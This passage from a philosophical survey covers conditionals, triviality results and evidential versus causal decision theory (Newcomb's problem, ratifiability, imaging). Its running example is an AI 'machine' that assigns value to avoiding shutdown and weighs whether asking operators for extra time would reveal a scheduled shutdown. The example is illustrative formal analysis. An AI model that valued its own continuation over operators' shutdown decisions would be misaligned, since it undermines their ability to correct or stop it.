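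Lewis assumed that a conditional has a fixed meaning because he couldn't see how people could otherwise disagree about it or change their minds about it. In *Probabilities of Conditionals: Three Easy Pieces*, van Fraassen (2024) thinks that disagreements about probability show how they could. Peter tells Paul, "If you jumped from here you would die." Paul replies that he wouldn't die, because he would never jump without a safety net. The dispute hardly changes if we add "most probably" to both remarks. Each man is expressing his own opinion about what would happen if Paul jumped.

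In one of the constructions van Fraassen published in 1976, a conditional's meaning depends on the agent's whole credence function, so the slightest shift in probability can change the meaning. Bacon finds this excessive. On his account, the meaning depends only on which possibilities the speaker's evidence leaves open in each world. Bob can then know what Alice's sentence means without knowing whether she has heard anything about the coin.

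It isn't obvious that suitable propositions exist, and the question is partly mathematical. Bacon constructs models in which his principle holds for conditionals nested to any depth. Pruss (2019), in *Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities without Triviality*, proves that any probability space can be extended to one with a conditional that satisfies the Thesis and several standard axioms. This goes further than the finite enlargement described earlier, which limited the depth of nesting. By Hájek's counting argument, though, the extended space will generally need infinitely many probability values. As with the finite enlargement, the conditional satisfies the Thesis for one set of credences and may no longer do so once the machine learns something.

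Bacon's conditionals also obey a weaker logic than Stalnaker's. In Stalnaker's logic, if "if A, then B" and "if B, then A" are both true, then for any C, "if A, then C" is true exactly when "if B, then C" is. Bacon gives up this law, along with the idea that a conditional is about the most similar world where A is true, and uses chance in place of similarity.

### Drawing worlds at random

Van Fraassen had already used chance in this way in 1976, in a second construction that Kaufmann (2022) explains in *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals*. It uses endless sequences of random draws from the five worlds, in which each world's chance on every draw is the machine's credence in it. The first world drawn serves as the actual world, and it alone determines whether ordinary propositions such as K or S are true. The conditional R → S is true of a sequence if S holds at the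 first world in it where R holds.

The machine asks and the operators shut it down in the first world with probability 0.34. With probability 0.60 the first world is one where it stays silent, and the second draw then has the same 0.34 chance of settling the matter in favour of S, and so on:

P(R → S) = 0.34 + 0.60 × 0.34 + 0.60² × 0.34 + ... = 0.34 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.85

Sequences in which the machine never asks have probability zero. The same calculation works for any A and B with P(A) above zero, so simple conditionals always satisfy the Thesis.

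Since R → S is a set of sequences, the machine can deny it or combine it with other propositions. For example, the machine might consider whether its shutdown is on the schedule or the operators would let it carry on if it asked. This disjunction is true of sequences that start with worlds 1, 3 or 4, and of 15 per cent of those that start with world 5, so its probability is 0.50 + 0.072, or about 0.57. The nested conditional about the schedule also has a probability. K and R → S are both true with probability 0.32 + 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.422, and dividing by 0.85, the probability of R → S, gives about 0.50.

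The trouble starts when the machine learns something, such as ¬S, that the operators will not shut it down. Conditionalization then keeps only the sequences that start with worlds 3 or 5, which had a total probability of 0.54. R → S is false in all the sequences that start with world 3, but it is still true in 85 per cent of those that start with world 5, because the later draws follow the old credences. The machine's credence in "if I ask, they will shut me down" is now 0.408 / 0.54, or about 0.76, even though the conditional probability of S given R and ¬S is 0.

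The machine can avoid this by updating its five credences first and then imagining a new series of draws from them, which gives the correct answer, 0. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz recommend the same order. With this method, the machine also needs to store only the five credences, because they determine the probability of every set of sequences.

Van Fraassen accepts that credences which satisfy the Thesis aren't closed under conditionalization, and he explains why this isn't a defect. In the sequence model, "I will stay silent, and it is not the case that if I ask, they will shut me down" has probability 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09. But the machine can't be certain of it, because certainty would make P(R) zero, and P(S|R) would then be undefined when it should be 0. Van Fraassen compares such sentences with G. E. Moore's paradox, in which "it is snowing and I do not believe that it is snowing" may well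 be true, although nobody could sensibly believe it. He finds the same pattern in sentences without conditionals. "The die won't land on six, but the chance of a six is not zero" is probably true of a fair die, but anyone certain of both parts would rule out something they were sure had a chance of happening.

The model also gives strange answers about some nested conditionals. In another of Bacon's examples, seven of ten vases are fragile, and two of the fragile ones are priceless. There has been an earthquake, and some vases may have fallen. How confident should you be that vase eight is priceless, if it broke if it was dropped? Bacon's answer is 2/7, or about 0.29, because two of the seven vases that break if dropped are priceless. Kaufmann shows that, on plausible assumptions, the sequence model gives a lower figure unless the vase certainly fell. If there is a 10 per cent chance that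 it fell, the figure is about 0.21. This happens because, when the vase stays on its shelf, the model draws another world to determine whether it would have broken, and vase eight may be fragile in one world and shatterproof in the next. Bacon's own formal model, which uses sequences of sequences, gives the same low figure.

Kaufmann's remedy is to let facts that don't depend on the fall, such as the vase's fragility, constrain what happens at worlds where the vase doesn't fall. For the machine, the corresponding fact is the schedule, so later draws should come only from worlds with the same schedule as the first. R → S is then true of every sequence that starts with world 4 and of a quarter of those that start with world 5. The probability of the nested conditional about the schedule rises from 0.50 to 0.44 / 0.58, or about 0.76, and that of the either-or belief rises from 0.57 to 0.86.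 The 0.86 seems right, because the either-or belief is false only if the schedule is empty and the operators would still shut the machine down for asking, which has probability 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.14.

But the probability of R → S itself is now 0.34 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.58, so the Thesis fails. The sequences were meant to keep the probability of this simple conditional at 0.85, but the adjustment that makes sense of compound conditionals changes it to the causal figure. Kaufmann finds that the sequence model violates the Thesis for some very complex sentences even without the adjustment. Bacon's sequences of sequences satisfy the Thesis at every finite depth, and Kaufmann thinks a combination of the two approaches may work best.

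### Values between true and false

Jeffrey and Stalnaker proposed a simpler way to get the same average. They treated a conditional as a random variable, which is a quantity that has a numerical value at each world. "If A, then B" has the value 1 where A and B are both true, 0 where A is true and B false, and P(B|A) where A is false. The machine's credence in a conditional is its expected value, the average of the values weighted by the credences of the worlds:

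0.34 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.85

*Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) bases a similar account on Bruno de Finetti's explanation of conditional probability in terms of bets. Suppose the machine pays $0.85 for a ticket on "if I ask, they will shut me down". The ticket pays $1 if the machine asks and they shut it down, and nothing if it asks and they don't. If it doesn't ask, it gets its $0.85 back. The value of the conditional at each world is what the ticket pays there. In worlds 4 and 5 that value reflects the machine's own opinion, so the conditional isn't objectively true or false there. This account treats the price of the ticket as basic, rather than the ratio of credences, so a machine that was certain of staying silent could still have a probability conditional on asking.

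Sanfilippo and colleagues extend the account to compounds. A conjunction of two conditionals has the value 1 if both are true and 0 if either is false. If one is true and the other has a false "if" clause, the conjunction takes the conditional probability of the untested one. Here is how this works for "if I ask, they will shut me down, and if I don't, they won't":

| World | Credence | R → S | ¬R → ¬S | Both |
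|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Expected value | | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

If presuppositions cancelled out in the way Schwarz suggests, the same sentence would get 0.82, the probability that whichever conditional the machine tests turns out true. The figure of 0.68 is lower because the untested conditional might have failed too.

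Jeffrey and Stalnaker allowed a conditional inside the "then" clause but not the "if" clause. Sanfilippo and colleagues allow conditionals in both. To find the credence in a conditional whose "if" clause is a conditional, they divide the expected value of the two clauses together by the expected value of the "if" clause. For the nested belief about the schedule, this gives 0.422 / 0.85, or about 0.50, as in the sequence model. Kaufmann's vase example is therefore a problem for this approach too.

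Igor Douven and Richard Dietz argue that any conditional that satisfies the Thesis is too independent of its "if" clause. Harry doubts that Sue passed her exam, and is surprised to see her buying skiing equipment. He then hears that if she passed, she will go on a skiing holiday. Surely he should now think it more likely that she passed. But on the Thesis, the conditional is no evidence that she did. Likewise, the machine's credence that it will ask, given R → S, is 0.34 / 0.85 = 0.40, the same as before.

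Sanfilippo and colleagues reply that Harry is also using what he saw in the shop. If he adds to the conditional the information that Sue is going skiing, his credence that she passed can rise but can't fall. They also deny that the conditional and its "if" clause are independent. They say only that the two are uncorrelated, since the machine's asking changes the spread of the conditional's values but not their average. If the machine stays silent, the value of R → S is exactly 0.85. If it asks, the value is 1 or 0, with an average of 0.85.

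On this account, Lewis's proof fails because it relies on import-export, a rule that treats "if B, then if A, C" as equivalent to "if A and B, then C". Steps 2 and 3 of the proof can be derived from this rule and the Thesis. Sanfilippo and colleagues reject the rule and keep the law of total probability. Given S, the expected value of R → S is then 0.442 / 0.46, or about 0.96, where Lewis had 1. Given ¬S, it is about 0.76, where he had 0. Weighted by P(S) and P(¬S), the two values average 0.85, as the Thesis requires.

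But import-export is hard to give up. "If they don't shut me down, then if I ask, they will shut me down" sounds absurd, yet on this account the machine should give it 0.76. Khoo and Mandelkern, in *Triviality Results and the Relationship between Logical and Natural Languages*, looked for English sentences that break the rule and found no convincing case in which one form was necessarily true and the other wasn't. "If it's raining, then if Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining" seems just as certain as "if it's raining and Bob brought his umbrella, then it's raining". They still reject import-export as a law of logic. They think the evidence concerns English sentences, and that the inner "if" needn't express the same proposition it would on its own. It could then be right to give the absurd sentence a credence of 0, even if a formula that looks just like it should get 0.76.

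The 0.76 could be the value of a bet the machine has already made. If the machine bought its ticket for $0.85 and then learned ¬S, the ticket could no longer win, but it would still be worth about $0.76, because the machine would probably stay silent and get its money back. A new ticket on the same conditional would be worth nothing, since the refund would now be zero. The machine could store the values of R → S as a column in its table, but whenever it learned something that changed P(S|R), it would have to rewrite the entries for the worlds where it stays silent.

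## Jeffrey's decision theory and the probability of one's own act

A machine that only has to choose an act may not need a conditional proposition at all. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, published in 1965, evaluates acts by conditional probabilities, so "shutdown if asked" doesn't have to be true or false in the worlds where the machine stays silent. Lewis's proofs therefore do not affect the theory. But P(S|R) is a ratio with P(R) as its denominator, so the machine needs a credence in its own act, R. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have such a credence while it is still deliberating.

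### The desirability of an act

The statistician Leonard Savage had kept acts, states of the world and consequences apart, and gave probabilities only to states. Jeffrey made them all propositions of one kind, each with a probability and a value, a step that Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, regards as the trademark of his approach. An act is then a proposition that the agent can make true, such as R or ¬R. Its desirability is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act:

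des(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(O|A) × V(O)

Suppose the machine gives shutdown the value 0, running on after staying silent 100, and running on with the extra time it requested 160. Then:

des(R) = 0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 160 = 24

des(¬R) = 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 100 = 80

The rule is to choose the act with the highest score, which here is silence. This is evidential decision theory.

The formula applies to every proposition with positive probability, not only to acts. The desirability of K is 0, because a scheduled machine is always shut down, and the desirability of ¬K is about 103. These figures, like the scores for R and ¬R, measure how welcome each proposition would be as news. Learning that it had asked would be bad news for the machine, mainly because having asked would suggest that a shutdown was scheduled.

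The scores change if the machine reads the schedule before choosing. If the schedule is empty, asking scores 0.75 × 160 = 120 and silence scores 100. If the schedule lists the shutdown, both score 0. So nothing the machine could read would make silence the better choice, yet it prefers silence by 56 points before reading.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, sets it in a game show. You will receive an opaque box, and you may also take a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted your choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she predicted that you would leave the transparent box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take it. You are 99 per cent confident that she was right, whichever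 you do. With a dollar as the unit of value, the scores are:

des(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

des(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The formula recommends one box, as it would for any oracle whose accuracy was above 50.05 per cent. Many philosophers think this is wrong, because the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way you end up $1,000 richer by taking both. Kment also gives a version of the argument that he traces to Nozick. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both whatever you saw, and it seems sensible to make the choice you know you would make with better information. By the same argument, the machine should ask, since a machine that had read its schedule would never have reason to prefer silence.

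Critics conclude that desirability measures an act's value as news when it should measure the value of its effects. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives an example in which smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion that some people are born with causes both smoking and cancer. Under evidential decision theory, people should not smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining would not lower their risk of cancer.

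### Defending the evidential verdict

One defence is that machines that stay silent get better results. If the machine's credences match the frequencies, machines that stay silent average 80 and machines that ask average 24. Causal decision theorists reply that the silent machines mostly had empty schedules and would have done even better by asking. Wolfgang Spohn accepted that sort of reply for decades, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he called it "self-pitying" for a theory of rationality to complain that irrationality gets the rewards.

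Arif Ahmed defends evidential theory with cases in which the argument for taking both boxes seems to lead to the wrong choice. In one that Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do. Let D be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that you won't raise your arm. Raising it wins $10 if D is true and loses $1 if D is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if D is true and loses $10 if D is false. You can't affect D, and raising your arm is $9 better either way. But if you raise it, D is false and you lose $1, and if you keep it down, D is true and you win $1. Ahmed says you should keep your arm down, and Kment agrees.

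This shows that comparing acts state by state isn't always reliable, but it doesn't establish that the evidential verdict is right for the machine. In Ahmed's case, each act is impossible in one of the two states, so you could never collect the $10 prize that makes raising your arm look attractive. In the machine's table, both acts are possible under either schedule. Kment proposes scoring an act by the evidential rule on the assumption that facts outside your influence determine your act, and by the causal rule on the assumption that they don't, then averaging the two scores. The schedule alone doesn't determine the machine's request, and the five worlds don't settle whether everything outside the machine's influence does.

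The philosopher Ellery Eells accepted that taking both boxes is right, and argued in 1982 that Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer once the agent takes its knowledge of itself into account. As Spohn explains the argument, whatever causes both the prediction and the choice can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the prediction from the act.

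Suppose the evening test measured how inclined the machine was to ask, the operators used nothing else, and the machine can now observe that inclination. Its credence in K is then the same, q, whether or not it asks. The formula gives asking a score of 120 × (1 − q) and silence a score of 100 × (1 − q), so asking scores higher unless q is 1.

Eells's reply works only if introspection removes almost all of the correlation. If the credence in K given silence is still 0.20, silence has the higher expected value whenever the credence in K given asking is above one third. In Newcomb's problem, where the threshold is 50.05 per cent, an even weaker correlation is enough. A test that detected something the machine couldn't observe in itself might easily leave a correlation that strong.

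Spohn describes a case that introspection doesn't solve. Suppose the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person who knew this would not want to have the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the agent decides early enough to influence the prediction. A machine that decided before the test would do best to choose silence, because its decision would help keep the schedule empty. The machine in the example hasn't decided yet. Spohn says people can be committed to a choice without ever reflecting on it, though he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

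### When the agent is sure it will not act

Suppose the machine becomes certain that it will stay silent, so that P(R) is 0. P(S|R) is then undefined, so Jeffrey's formula gives asking no score, and the machine can't use the formula to conclude that asking would have been worse.

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper and the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi each developed a theory that starts from conditional probabilities, without defining them as ratios. For any permitted condition A, the probabilities given A obey the ordinary rules, P(A|A) is 1, and

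P(B and C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Rényi specified which propositions could serve as conditions and excluded the impossible proposition. Popper allowed every proposition as a condition, and gave everything probability 1 under an impossible condition. On either theory, P(S|R) can have a value when P(R) is 0. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek would prefer to read Jeffrey's formula as using conditional probabilities of this kind. He argues that the probability of a proposition given itself should be 1 even if the proposition has no unconditional probability.

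But these rules don't determine the value. They require P(R and S) to equal P(R) × P(S|R), which is 0 = 0 × P(S|R), and any number satisfies that. A machine certain of silence has credence 0.20 in K, and silence scores 80. Asking scores 120 × (1 − P(K|R)), which is more than 80 if P(K|R) is below one third and less if it is above. The axioms allow the machine to keep its old figure of 0.80 but don't require it to. Keeping that figure makes sense if whatever convinced the machine that it would stay silent had no bearing on what a request would reveal.

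Another solution is never to let the probability of an act reach zero. The ratio is then always defined, and many philosophers have wanted every possible proposition to have positive probability anyway. But a ratio of two tiny credences depends on why they are tiny. If the credences in worlds 1, 2 and 3 shrink in proportion, P(K|R) stays at 0.80 and asking still scores 24. But suppose the machine thinks that it could ask only by a random slip, like the "trembling hand" that game theorists use to model unintended moves. A slip is no evidence about the schedule, so P(K|R) is 0.20 and asking scores 96, which beats silence. P(R) might be one in a million in both cases, so the score depends on the machine's explanation of how it might come to ask.

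Levi points out that something can have probability zero without being ruled out. The proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses converges to one half with probability 1, yet other results remain possible. A machine that assigns probability zero to asking, without ruling it out, can still treat asking as an option. If the machine has ruled it out completely, perhaps after reading its own program, Levi would say that there is no longer a choice to evaluate.

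### Credence in one's own options

Levi and Spohn think that a deliberating agent should have no credences about which of its present options it will choose. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Both support this view with arguments about bets. Other people may still predict the agent's choice, and Levi allows the agent to predict its own future choices.

Spohn published his in 1977, and Hájek reconstructs it roughly as follows.

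1. Whether an agent should accept a bet on its own act depends only on the net gain, which is the prize minus the price.
2. A fair betting rate is a ratio, the price divided by the prize, at which the agent would as readily buy the bet as sell it.
3. Bets with the same ratio can offer different net gains, so no ratio separates the bets worth taking from the rest, and the agent has no fair betting rate for its act.
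4. A credence is a fair betting rate.
5. The agent therefore has no credence in its act.

For the machine, asking is 56 points worse than staying silent. A ticket that costs 100 and pays 160 if the machine asks has a net gain of 60, so buying it and asking yields 84, compared with 80 for staying silent without a ticket. A ticket that costs 50 and pays 80 has the same ratio of payout to price, but its net gain of 30 is too small to make asking worthwhile.

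Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that the first premise assumes the machine is sure to ask once it has bought the ticket. If it might change its mind, it could lose the price of the ticket. The machine could be sure of asking only if it were certain of acting rationally. But an agent that is certain of this, and can work out which act is best, is certain of what it will do. It therefore has the kind of belief that the argument is meant to exclude.

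Levi's argument goes further, because it tries to show what the credence would have to be.

1. The machine prefers silence to asking, and it can combine either act with buying or refusing a ticket that pays 10 if it stays silent.
2. At any price up to 10, none of the four combinations is better than buying the ticket and staying silent. The fair price is therefore 10, and the fair betting rate is 1.
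3. If credences are fair betting rates, the machine is certain that it will stay silent.
4. An act that the agent is certain it won't perform isn't one of its options.
5. Silence is therefore the machine's only option, and by the same reasoning no agent ever has an option that is worse than another.
6. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out. Since they should sometimes do so, agents should not have credences in their options.

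Rabinowicz rejects the second step. He compares the machine to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate together. The motorist may still be unwilling to accelerate if there is some doubt about the swerve. Likewise, a machine that is willing to buy a ticket and stay silent may be unwilling to buy the ticket if there is some doubt about its silence. Levi answers that the combination is itself an option, so there is no room for doubt about half of it. In his view, an agent that considers the bet separately from the choice is no longer deliberating about the act.

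Hájek objects to the third step, and his objection also applies to Spohn's argument. Offering someone a bet can change the probability of what the bet is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. If betting rates fail in such a case, that shows only that bets are a bad way to measure the credence. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. Hájek also disputes the fourth step, because someone who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white.

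Rabinowicz suggests a bet that would not affect the agent's motives. The machine could agree to either buy or sell a ticket on its act at a stated price, and the other party would decide which. As long as the machine has no idea which side it will be on, the agreement gives it no reason to favour either act. If it judges the agreement by the worse of the two possibilities, it will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals its credence that it will perform the act. Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be this ignorant in practice.

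The betting arguments are therefore weak unless one already believes that credences are betting rates. Spohn argues more simply that the probability of an act plays no part in choosing it. The machine's scores partly support this. They stay at 24 and 80 if P(R) falls from 0.40 to 0.01, as long as the probabilities conditional on each act stay the same. An agent could have those conditional probabilities without a credence in the act, and Rabinowicz thinks that a version of evidential theory could use them alone. Levi accepts only theories of this kind. He rejects Jeffrey's own version, along with causal decision theory where the two conflict.

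But the machine also has a credence in K, and this determines its credence in asking:

P(R) = (P(K) − P(K|¬R)) / (P(K|R) − P(K|¬R)) = (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40

If the agent may not have a credence in asking, and it regards a request as evidence about the schedule, then it may not have a credence in K either. It would have to give up its opinion about what the operators did last night as soon as it began to deliberate, and form one again once it had decided. Levi and Spohn accept that their ban extends to propositions like K. Hájek thinks this counts against the ban, because credences should change in response to evidence, and starting to deliberate isn't evidence about what the operators did.

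### Choosing for the person one will be

Jeffrey wanted his theory to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the 1983 second edition of his book, he added a test called ratifiability, which tells agents to choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. An act is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, performing it scores at least as well as performing any alternative. The test distinguishes the decision from the act, since the agent might decide on an act and then fail to perform it.

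Suppose that the machine's decision gives the same evidence about the schedule as the act did before, and that the act adds no further evidence.

| Final decision | Credence in K | Score for asking | Score for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.80 | 24 | 20 |
| Stay silent | 0.20 | 96 | 80 |

Whether a machine has decided to ask or to stay silent, it does better by asking, so only asking is ratifiable. For the same reason, only taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem.

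The figure of 96 is the same as the score for asking when the machine could ask only by a random slip, because asking after a final decision to stay silent would be a slip. A machine that was certain that it would carry out its decisions would give such a slip probability zero, and the ratio formula would again give no score. Jeffrey became dissatisfied with ratifiability and later argued that people who face Newcomb's problem aren't really making a choice. Joyce (2007) replies in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so a deliberating agent can create evidence about what it will do that outweighs any earlier correlation.

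Sometimes no act passes the test. In a story that Kocurek retells, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. You can stay or flee to Aleppo, but whichever you decide, you should expect him in the city you chose and would do better in the other.

*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) works through a numerical case from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are aiming a gun at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 because he will have you tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. You may have a brain lesion that would make you miss. Thirty per cent of people have it, and 70 per cent of them shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The probability that you have the lesion is therefore 0.75 given that you shoot and 0.125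 given that you don't. Once you have decided to shoot, shooting has an expected value of 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so you would do better not to shoot. Once you have decided not to shoot, shooting has an expected value of 10 − 20 × 0.125 = 7.5, so you would do better to shoot.

Tossing a coin doesn't help. Deciding to toss one gives you no evidence about the lesion, so its probability stays at 0.30. Shooting then scores 4, so it beats leaving the choice to the coin. Jeffrey's original formula does give an answer, which is to hold back, since shooting scores −5 and holding back scores 0. Egan thinks holding back is the only rational choice.

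Joyce disagrees, and his solution gives credences in one's own acts the role that Spohn said they lacked. At the start, shooting looks better, with a score of 4, but only because you think you are unlikely to do it. Noticing that it looks better makes you more confident that you will shoot, and so more confident that you have the lesion, which lowers its score. Deliberation should continue until these adjustments stop, which happens when the probability of the lesion is 0.5 and both acts score 0. Joyce thinks you may then choose either.

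Your credence in shooting at that point depends on which of your other beliefs stayed fixed. It is 0.60 if your view of what shooting indicates about the lesion stayed the same, and 0.40 if your view of the lesion's influence on shooting did. Joyce is inclined towards 0.40, which treats the act as partly an effect of the lesion, but says he has no principled argument against 0.60.

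## Causal accounts of supposing an act

The evidential scores of 24 for asking and 80 for silence depend on what each act would reveal about the schedule. Causal decision theory scores an act by what would happen if the agent brought it about, so it uses P(S//R) where the evidential theory uses P(S|R). Philosophers have proposed four main ways of calculating P(S//R): moving credence between possible worlds, averaging over hypotheses about causes, averaging over objective chances, and taking the credence that a counterfactual is true. Each method can give 0.58 for the machine, but they require different assumptions.

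### Moving credence between worlds

Lewis described the simplest method, called imaging, in the same 1976 paper as his triviality proof. To suppose A, one moves the whole credence of each world w to a single world f<sub>A</sub>(w), the nearest world to w in which A is true. P(B//A) is then the total credence that ends up on worlds where B is true:

P(B//A) = sum of P(w) over every world w such that B is true at f<sub>A</sub>(w)

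If A is already true at a world, the credence assigned to that world stays there. This assumption, called strong centering, means that a world where A is true is the only nearest A-world to itself.

When the machine supposes R, worlds 1, 2 and 3 therefore keep their credence. In world 4 a shutdown is on the schedule and the machine is silent, so that world's 0.12 goes to world 1, where the schedule is the same but the machine asks. It is less clear where world 5's 0.48 should go, because the schedule is empty and the machine asks in both world 2 and world 3. The operators shut the machine down only in world 2, so moving all 0.48 there makes P(S//R) 0.94, while moving it all to world 3 makes it 0.46.

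In 1982 the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors generalized the method so that one can divide a world's credence among several others. If ι<sub>w</sub>(B|A) is the share of w's credence that goes to A-worlds where B is true, then

P(B//A) = sum over worlds w of P(w) × ι<sub>w</sub>(B|A)

When an unscheduled machine asks, the operators shut it down with probability 0.25, so a quarter of world 5's credence goes to world 2 and the rest to world 3.

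| World | Credence | After learning R | After supposing R | After supposing ¬R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (K, R, S) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 (¬K, R, S) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 (¬K, R, ¬S) | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 4 (K, ¬R, S) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 (¬K, ¬R, ¬S) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

P(S//R) is 0.44 + 0.14 = 0.58, and P(S//¬R) is 0.44. With the values used before, the causal scores are:

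asking: 0.58 × 0 + 0.42 × 160 = 67.2

silence: 0.44 × 0 + 0.56 × 100 = 56

Causal decision theory recommends asking, and evidential decision theory recommends silence. On the causal calculation, asking raises the risk of shutdown by 0.14, not 0.65. Learning R preserves the ratios between the worlds that remain, whereas supposing R preserves the credence in K. Since that credence is the same for both acts, asking scores higher than silence unless the machine is certain that its shutdown is on the schedule. If it read an empty schedule, it would also prefer to ask.

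Imaging alone doesn't guarantee a causal answer. Schwarz points out in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance* that redistributing every world's credence in proportion to P(w|A) gives the ordinary conditional probability. Strong centering doesn't prevent this. The machine could leave the credence in worlds 1, 2 and 3 where it is and spread the 0.60 from worlds 4 and 5 over them in the ratio 0.80 to 0.05 to 0.15, which would make P(S//R) 0.34 + 0.51 = 0.85. To get 0.58, it has to move credence only between worlds with the same schedule.

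On Lewis's account, the nearest worlds where an act A is performed share the actual world's history until shortly before the act, depart from it just enough to make A true, and follow its laws afterwards. But people also use counterfactuals to reason backwards, as in "if I were to ask, that would be because I was the type they schedule for shutdown". Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, thinks this makes counterfactuals an unfortunate choice for decision theory. Someone who wants to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, he notes, can say that if they took both, the predictor would have foreseen it. He prefers conditionals like "if I ask, they will shut me down", understood as claims about the futures still open when the agent chooses.

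### Dependency hypotheses and chances

In 1981 Lewis proposed a formula that states directly what to hold fixed. A dependency hypothesis is a full specification of how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and the agent can't influence which. If K<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>2</sub> and so on are the hypotheses, then

P(B//A) = sum over i of P(K<sub>i</sub>) × P(B|A and K<sub>i</sub>)

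For the machine, the hypotheses are that its shutdown is on the schedule and that the schedule is empty:

P(S//R) = 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.58

P(S//¬R) = 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0 = 0.44

The evidential figure of 0.85 averages the same two numbers, 1 and 0.25, with different weights.

Brian Skyrms used the same formula. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Skyrms found counterfactuals too ambiguous to use as a basis, so he defined a hypothesis as a complete description of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, such as "the schedule is empty". Lewis's hypotheses are sets of counterfactuals about chance, such as "if I asked, the chance of shutdown would be 0.25, and if I stayed silent, it would be 0". Gallow proves that the two versions give the same scores under fairly general conditions.

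One can also use chances without dependency hypotheses. A chance is an objective probability, like a fair coin's probability of landing heads, and the agent may be unsure what it is. If Ch(B|A) is the chance of B given A, then

P(B//A) = sum over x of x × P(Ch(B|A) = x)

The machine has credence 0.44 that its chance of shutdown given a request is 1, and credence 0.56 that it is 0.25, so the expected chance is again 0.58. These must be the chances just before the act, because the schedule itself was still partly a matter of chance the previous evening.

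Schwarz shows that the last two formulas are both forms of imaging. One moves credence according to the chances at each world, and the other according to the probabilities conditional on that world's dependency hypothesis. They can give different results when the agent has evidence about how a chance process turned out. Suppose the machine learns that the operators will not shut it down, but does not learn whether it will ask. Only worlds 3 and 5 remain, with credences of about 0.11 and 0.89. How likely is it now that the operators would shut it down if it asked?

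- By dependency hypotheses, the answer is 0, because shutdown no longer has any credence in the worlds where the machine asks.
- By expected chance, it is 0.25, because the schedule must be empty.
- By imaging with strong centering, it is 0.11 × 0 + 0.89 × 0.25, or about 0.22.

The imaging figure is the most sensible. If the machine is in fact going to ask, its asking won't lead to shutdown, and if it is going to stay silent, the operators' reaction to a request is as uncertain as before. The dependency formula fails here because it treats evidence that the machine will survive as evidence that asking is safe.

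Imaging can also give the wrong answer. In a case Schwarz discusses, someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, provided that your betting had no effect on the toss. But if one considers worlds that match the actual one until the moment of the bet and leaves the rest to chance, you win in only half of them, because the toss comes after the bet. To get the right answer, one must also hold the outcome of the toss fixed, since the bet wouldn't have affected it.

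### Making the counterfactual a proposition

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in 1978, used the credence that a counterfactual is true, as Stalnaker had suggested in a letter to Lewis. An act's score on their account is

U(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(A □→ O) × V(O)

This requires R □→ S to be a proposition with credence 0.58. No set of the five worlds has that total. The nearest are 0.56 and 0.60. The machine can reach it only by splitting world 5 into a part with credence 0.12, where a request would have led to shutdown, and a part with credence 0.36, where it wouldn't. R □→ S is then true in worlds 1, 2 and 4 and in the smaller part of world 5:

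P(R □→ S) = 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.58

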